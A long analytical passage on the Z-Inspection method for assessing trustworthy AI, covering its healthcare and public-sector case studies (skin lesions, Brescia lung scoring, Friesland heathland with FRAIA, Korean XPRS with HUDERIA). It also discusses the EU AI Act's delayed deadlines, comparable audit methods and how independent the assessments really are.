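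According to *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, 35 experts took part in three online workshops on the prototype. They first asked whether it was really needed. The dermatologists wanted help deciding which lesions to remove. They remove roughly 6 to 22 for every melanoma they find, partly because they fear lawsuits if they miss one.

The experts in evidence-based medicine, who argued partly from general practice, were more worried about overdiagnosis, the correct diagnosis of a disease that would never have harmed the patient. They cited an Australian estimate that 54% of melanomas diagnosed in women in 2012, and 58% of those in men, were overdiagnosed.

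No known test shows which early melanomas will spread. The dermatologists concluded that doctors should find and remove melanomas early, since waiting could be fatal for some patients and the operation is usually small. Their opponents replied that no good trial evidence shows that screening reduces deaths. High survival rates don't prove that screening saves lives, because people with harmless melanomas survive anyway. The team's patient representative objected that only a patient can judge whether a harm is small.

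The dispute affects how to evaluate such a tool. The team proposed comparing its false positives and false negatives with those of current practice, using laboratory examination of the tissue as the reference. A tool with fewer of both would pass, one with more of both would fail, and a mixed result would be judged by how serious each kind of error is. But this comparison counts a harmless melanoma as a correct detection, so a tool could pass and still increase overdiagnosis. The evidence-based medicine experts wanted to count harmful and harmless disease separately. This is the right distinction, but without a test to tell the two apart in individual patients, researchers would have to look at death rates across large groups.

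The experts also disagreed about skin colour. The training images included no dark skin. Some argued that this bias could be fair, because melanoma is 20 to 30 times rarer among Black people than among white people. But Black patients who develop melanoma are more likely to die of it. The team reached no final conclusion. A disease's rarity in one group might justify spending less on a tool for that group, but not using an unreliable tool on them. The team advised restricting the system to the lighter skin types in its training data and telling users about its limits.

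The DFKI engineers had not addressed overdiagnosis before the workshops. Afterwards they redefined the system's aim, although the account does not specify the new one. It leaves the revised design, its validation and the involvement of patient groups to later stages. The workshops changed how the designers understood the problem, but there is no evidence yet that they led to a better tool.

### Brescia: scoring lung damage

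In March 2020, radiologists at the Spedali Civili hospital in Brescia began using the Brixia score to describe lung damage in COVID-19 patients. They divide a lung X-ray into six zones and rate each from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 18. Engineers and radiologists at the University of Brescia then built a deep learning system, BS-Net, to estimate the score. Its networks locate the lungs, align the image and rate each zone in less than a minute. The system also reports its confidence and shows which areas influenced the score most.

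The developers used 4,703 X-rays from a single month of the first wave. Five radiologists agreed on a score for about 150 of the test images, but most images had a score from only one radiologist. Two radiologists can give considerably different scores without either being wrong, so the tests measured agreement with human judgement rather than with an objective amount of damage.

Allahabadi and colleagues describe the system's performance as high, but give no error rates and refer to the developers' own paper for the results. They report no apparent significant differences between age groups or sexes. The radiologists on the assessment team, who did not work at the hospital, found that the system located the lungs very accurately, but did not consider the score robust enough to differences in how staff take X-rays.

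The doctors on the team had doubts about its clinical value. The score measures how opaque the lungs look, which often doesn't affect treatment. A collapsed lung may need immediate treatment but would not raise the score, so a low score could falsely reassure a busy doctor.

The assessors selected five issues as the most important:

- **Unproven benefit:** no clinical trial had shown that the system helped patients or did no harm.
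- **Patient data:** the authorities had relaxed data protection rules in the emergency, and it was unclear whether this exemption had ended or whether the images were fully anonymous.
- **Transparency:** the score describes lung damage at one moment and is not specific to COVID-19, and patients may not know that AI was involved.
- **Influence on radiologists:** a radiologist who sees the system's score first may stay too close to it.
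- **Training data:** the dataset was small and came from one hospital, mostly from three of its nine types of X-ray machine.

Their ten recommendations include collecting more varied images from several hospitals, setting up a panel of patient representatives, commissioning an external audit and studying how doctors use the score. They also advise that radiologists should see the system's score only after writing their own report. The system originally worked this way, but the hospital's radiologists asked to see the score earlier because that suited their workflow. The team's radiologists warned that colleagues would not use a tool that took them extra time. The recommendation would reduce bias, but fewer people might use the system as a result.

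The assessors also want a trial, but they are inconsistent about what it should show. In describing the first issue, they would accept proof that a radiologist with the system does better than the system alone. In their recommendations, they require that a radiologist with the system do better than a radiologist alone. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the system needs the second comparison. Even if that comparison showed more accurate scores, patients' health would not necessarily improve.

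The hospital began experimental use in December 2020, and by mid-April 2021 the system had processed more than 19,000 images. Radiologists handled only a fraction of these through its interface, because the extreme overload of the first wave had not returned. Without that overload, the hospital had more time to test the system properly, which weakens the case for accepting less evidence in an emergency. The assessors did not investigate whether the scores changed radiologists' decisions. They also acknowledge that although their team included patient representatives, it lacked the perspective of patients treated for COVID-19 while the system was in use.

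## How it fits with rights assessments, the law and other AI audits

A hospital or public authority that completes a Z-Inspection does not receive a certificate. Vetter and colleagues write that the initiative is not a certifying body in any jurisdiction and the process does not aim at legal compliance. They suggest that a company seeking certification could use the process to check its claims beforehand. Lawyers on a team can warn of likely problems, but the system's owner still needs legal advice. In Copenhagen, for example, they warned about the software's status as a medical device. In two later cases, the group partly filled this legal gap by adding a human rights assessment.

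### Friesland: heathland and FRAIA

The law requires the Dutch province of Friesland to monitor biodiversity in its nature reserves, but ecologists survey the heathland only every 10 to 12 years. Nitrogen pollution helps grasses overgrow the heather, so the province hired a company to build a system that uses satellite images to estimate how far two species of grass have spread. Between May 2022 and January 2023, members of Z-Inspection assessed the prototype with staff of the province and of Rijks ICT Gilde, an IT unit of the Dutch interior ministry.

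They combined the usual process with the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which Utrecht University developed for the ministry in 2021. According to Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024), in *FRAIA in action*, government organisations can use it when they consider developing, buying or using an algorithm, or to evaluate one they already have. Its section on rights has seven steps:

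1. Does the algorithm affect a fundamental right?
2. Does specific legislation apply?
3. How serious is the infringement?
4. What objectives does the algorithm serve?
5. Is it suitable for achieving them?
6. Is it necessary, or would a milder measure do?
7. Do the objectives justify the effect on the right?

According to *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024), the pilot used only steps 1 and 3 of FRAIA because the team thought the others overlapped with Z-Inspection. The team then found FRAIA's four-level scale of seriousness too complex and suggested ways to reduce the risks instead, so little of FRAIA's own procedure remained beyond the first step. Steps 5 to 7 resemble the test European courts use to decide whether a state may restrict a right. The team considered the questions in these steps within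 the broader assessment, but this is looser than answering them one by one.

During the rights assessment, the team asked whether officials could uphold citizens' right to good administration if they based decisions on a system they could not explain, a question that matters to any public authority. The system was meant to promote the right to a healthy environment, and the team treated this as a claim that needed evidence. The team added this step itself, since FRAIA looks for harm to rights and not for benefits.

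Privacy turned out to be a minor concern. The technical experts established that each pixel covers at least ten metres, too coarse to identify anyone.

The possible effects on farmers show how the legal and ethical approaches differ. The team found no infringement of anyone's personal autonomy in a strictly legal sense. In the ethical assessment, the team also asked what would happen if the maps led to stricter rules on nitrogen. Farmers could lose income, although part of the nitrogen comes from other sources. The team therefore asked why a policy should target farmers and not, for example, car drivers. The ethical approach also let the team consider biodiversity for its own sake, whereas a right to a healthy environment protects nature for the benefit of people.

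The rights findings hold only while the province uses the system for monitoring. Boonstra and colleagues warn that using it for decisions about individuals, such as whether to license a business, would need special consideration.

Unlike in Copenhagen, the technical group had access to the code and data. According to Interoperable Europe, the group found the system 80% accurate, compared with 65% for maps made by people. These figures need caution because, as Boonstra and colleagues report, the developers counted the system and an ecologist as agreeing whenever both put the grass cover on the same side of 50%. Some test areas also lay close to training areas, which can make a system look better than it is. The group judged the prototype not ready for operational use, and the ecologists found that it tended to underestimate the spread of grass.

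The province reported that it had carried out several technical recommendations. It wrote a model card, which describes how the system works and how well, defined the measures for judging results, and began reporting how accuracy changes in places and years outside the training data. These steps are sensible responses to the assessors' concerns, although the report does not include the new accuracy figures. Policy makers were not yet using the system, partly because of concerns the assessment had raised and partly because it was an innovation project.

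Officials found the process useful but "intensive and time consuming". They recommended keeping the full version for complex, high-risk systems and using FRAIA alone for some others. Some participants also found it difficult to work in English, especially on ethical and legal points.

Boonstra and colleagues argue that Z-Inspection also adds to FRAIA, which provides questions but little guidance on avoiding conflicts of interest, checking the answers or coordinating experts. This seems right, but the pilot tested a heavily shortened FRAIA on a system that used no personal data. It is therefore weak evidence of how the two would work together on, say, an algorithm that selects people for benefit fraud investigations.

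### Korea: diabetes risk and HUDERIA

The Korean case concerned XPRS, a tool from Seoul National University that shows how much each gene and variant contributes to a person's polygenic risk score. The score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate the person's inherited risk of a disease, in this case type 2 diabetes. XPRS calculates each contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. The designers hope it will help doctors explain a high score to patients.

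*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* describes how one of three working groups added HUDERIA, a method from the Council of Europe. The Council is the continent's main human rights organisation and is separate from the EU. HUDERIA covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It considers how severe a harm would be, how many people it would affect, how likely it is and whether it is reversible. Its four steps are analysing risks in context, engaging with stakeholders, assessing impacts and planning how to reduce them.

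The group applied only the first step and had ChatGPT draft the answers because it was short of time and expertise. The draft was detailed and well organised, and it included points the group had missed. It also contained errors and generalities that needed substantial revision. Reviewing it was harder than usual because nobody in the group could explain the text or felt responsible for it.

From the draft, the group selected four areas of concern:

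- **Physical and mental integrity:** a high score could cause distress or lead to unnecessary treatment, especially if it later proved wrong.
- **Privacy:** the tool depends on large genetic databases, and insurers or employers could misuse its results.
- **Equality:** the developers trained the tool on Korean and Japanese data, so it may be less reliable for other people.
- **Children:** a score may mean less as a child develops, and hearing it could affect how the child sees themselves.

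The paper does not identify which points were new. Children may be one, since they are not on the group's own list of ethical issues. The other three overlap with that list, so HUDERIA may have added structure and legal grounding more than new problems.

This was a weak test of HUDERIA, because a vague answer could come from either the framework or ChatGPT, and the group did not try the other three steps. Leaving out stakeholder engagement was particularly unfortunate, because the group considered HUDERIA more rigorous than Z-Inspection there, and the paper names no patient representative among the assessors.

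The medical group found a more basic problem, which was that nobody had defined which clinical decision XPRS should support. The designers, who sat in this group, concluded that good predictions do not make a tool trustworthy if its purpose is unclear. They also accepted that an explanation useful to a geneticist may mean little to a doctor or patient. They now plan to study whether the explanations improve users' understanding and decisions. That study would test the tool's central claim, which the assessment could not do.

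### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places binding duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, good data, technical documentation and human oversight. In *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare*, Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025) argue on behalf of the initiative that developers should assess their systems before these duties apply. The Act's preamble refers to the AI HLEG guidelines, so an assessment based on them should help developers interpret the law. Assessing early also leaves time to correct any problems found. Brodersen and colleagues worry that organisations that only want to avoid fines will merely complete checklists and overlook real harms.

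Their paper's timetable, in which the duties for high-risk systems begin in August 2026, is out of date. On 24 July 2026 the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force three days later, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley. The amendment postpones the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of their makers and users, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

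*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for duties on the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for duties on AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Neither set of duties applies as of December 2026, though other parts of the Act do, including bans on certain practices and rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect.

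Annex III includes software that evaluates emergency calls, so the 2027 date would probably apply to a system like Copenhagen's. Diagnostic tools, such as those for skin lesions or chest X-rays, would usually fall under the 2028 date as medical devices.

The Korean group seems to have been wrong to conclude that XPRS would fall "squarely" under section 5(b) of Annex III if doctors used it in care, because that provision concerns people's creditworthiness. The more likely route is again the rules on medical devices, which would change the date and some of the duties. The group warned readers not to treat its analysis as legal advice, and this error is a good reason for owners to heed that warning.

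The delay makes Brodersen and colleagues' argument somewhat less urgent, but most of it still holds. An assessment can still show early that training data are unrepresentative or that users cannot oversee a system properly, and both matter under the Act. It does not produce the technical file, the logs or the quality management system that a developer also needs. Because the duties have not begun, nobody can yet know whether developers who have been through a Z-Inspection find compliance easier.

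An Interoperable Europe article suggests also using Z-Inspection after deployment, since the Act concentrates on checks before a system goes into use. But the Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market. The Dutch officials interviewed for the article said the process helped them understand the Act and deal with questions that formal compliance may not cover.

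### Other ways to audit AI

Vetter and colleagues compare Z-Inspection with several other methods. These include capAI, which Luciano Floridi and colleagues designed around the draft AI Act; the criteria for independent audits written by ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation; and DRESS-eAI, a risk assessment method by Anna Felländer and colleagues.

| Method | Who assesses | Against what | Output |
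|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Inspection | Volunteer experts together with the use-case owner | The AI HLEG guidelines or another set of values | Issues, tensions and non-binding recommendations |
| capAI | Mainly the organisation responsible for the system | The draft AI Act | Internal review, summary datasheet and scorecard |
| ForHumanity | Independent auditors | Fixed audit criteria | Certification if the system meets the criteria |
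| DRESS-eAI | An organisation, as part of its risk management | Ethical and societal risks | An account of the risks and ways to reduce them |

Vetter and colleagues find much in common among the methods, which all cover the setting as well as the software, draw on several disciplines and call for verifiable claims. They describe Z-Inspection as the least rigid. It has no list of common pitfalls or required evidence, so a team needs people who already know the process. But the team can focus on whatever matters in a particular case, and doctors or ecologists can contribute without much knowledge of AI or ethics.

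The lack of a list of required evidence seems a bigger drawback than they acknowledge. Owners can't know in advance what they will have to show, and one team may demand a clinical trial where another accepts an accuracy test. For a new kind of system, though, a fixed list would probably miss what matters most. Standard questions about cyber attacks or documentation would not have revealed that the Copenhagen software had trouble with callers who did not speak Danish.

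Vetter and colleagues accept that capAI is better for checking legal compliance. An organisation with a high-risk system might reasonably use Z-Inspection early, to find out what could go wrong, and a stricter method later, to prove it has met its obligations.

### How independent are the assessments?

Vetter and colleagues describe the initiative's assessments in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write that they conducted all of them as self-assessments together with the use-case owners, but later in the same article they refer to "multiple independent third-party assessments of real-world AI systems".

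The case that Z-Inspection is independent rests on its use of unpaid assessors and its exclusion of vendors. Assessors can still get useful information from a vendor they exclude. In the Friesland assessment, the vendor answered technical questions in interviews but took no part in the evaluation or the recommendations.

Owners, by contrast, have helped write the reports on their own systems. Staff of the Copenhagen emergency service co-authored the report on their software, as did provincial and ministry officials in Friesland and the designers of XPRS in Korea. This weakens the group's comparison with scientific peer review, where researchers do not help review their own papers.

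The ties were especially close in Korea. Zicari, who led the project, and Heejin Kim, a member of the group on ethics and human rights, work at the same graduate school as the tool's designers. The same research grant supported Kim and the designers. The ethics and human rights group also included an official from the Council of Europe committee that produced HUDERIA, and the group then compared HUDERIA with Z-Inspection. The Frankfurt lab's early rules on conflicts of interest would have ruled out such a team. Those rules can't fully apply to co-design, which requires designers to take part, but the result is not an outside audit.

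It makes sense to involve owners because they know how people use the system, can correct factual errors and may be more willing to act on advice they helped to shape. The group also publishes much of its work in open-access papers, including results unfavourable to the owners. Readers can examine the reasoning and find contradictions, such as the Copenhagen report's two accounts of the dispatchers' role in the design, but they often can't check the evidence because the data or software may be confidential. Most of these cases are better described as assisted self-assessments than as independent audits.

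### Reception and evidence of effect

International bodies have noticed the process but have not evaluated it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Friesland pilot in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The entry, *Assessment for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), quotes what it calls "our report" and repeats the pilot's own conclusions rather than reviewing them.

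Interoperable Europe's article is more critical. It says the process is hard to scale to large numbers of systems, and that results depend on who is on the team, so some ethical problems may receive too little attention. These are largely the participants' own criticisms, because the article relies on interviews with Zicari and two Dutch officials who co-authored the Friesland report. The initiative plans a quicker version and guidance on when the full process is worthwhile.

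No outside group appears to have published an evaluation of Z-Inspection or repeated one of its assessments to see if the conclusions would be similar. This may only be because the field is small, but it means the main claims for the process have not been independently checked.

The Friesland case provides the best evidence that an assessment changed what a system's owner did, because the province named specific recommendations it had carried out. But the account comes from the participants, and the province might have made some of the changes anyway before putting a prototype into use. The skin lesion team redefined its tool's aim and the XPRS designers planned a new study, but neither case yet shows that the system or care improved.

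Brodersen and colleagues go further, writing that applying the process in healthcare led to closer alignment with ethical principles and "increased stakeholder trust". They cite the group's 2022 report on its methods. The shorter version by Vetter and colleagues contains no measurement of trust before or after an assessment, and it describes its lessons as based on the authors' subjective experiences and opinions. Brodersen and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little evidence on how such assessments affect public trust or long-term performance in clinical use. Until someone measures the effect on trust, the claim is best read as the impression of people who took part.

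The initiative could collect better evidence without much expense. A year after each assessment, it could ask the system's owner which recommendations they had followed, request proof, and publish the answers alongside the assessment. To find out whether patients or staff trusted a system more, it would have to survey them before and after the changes.
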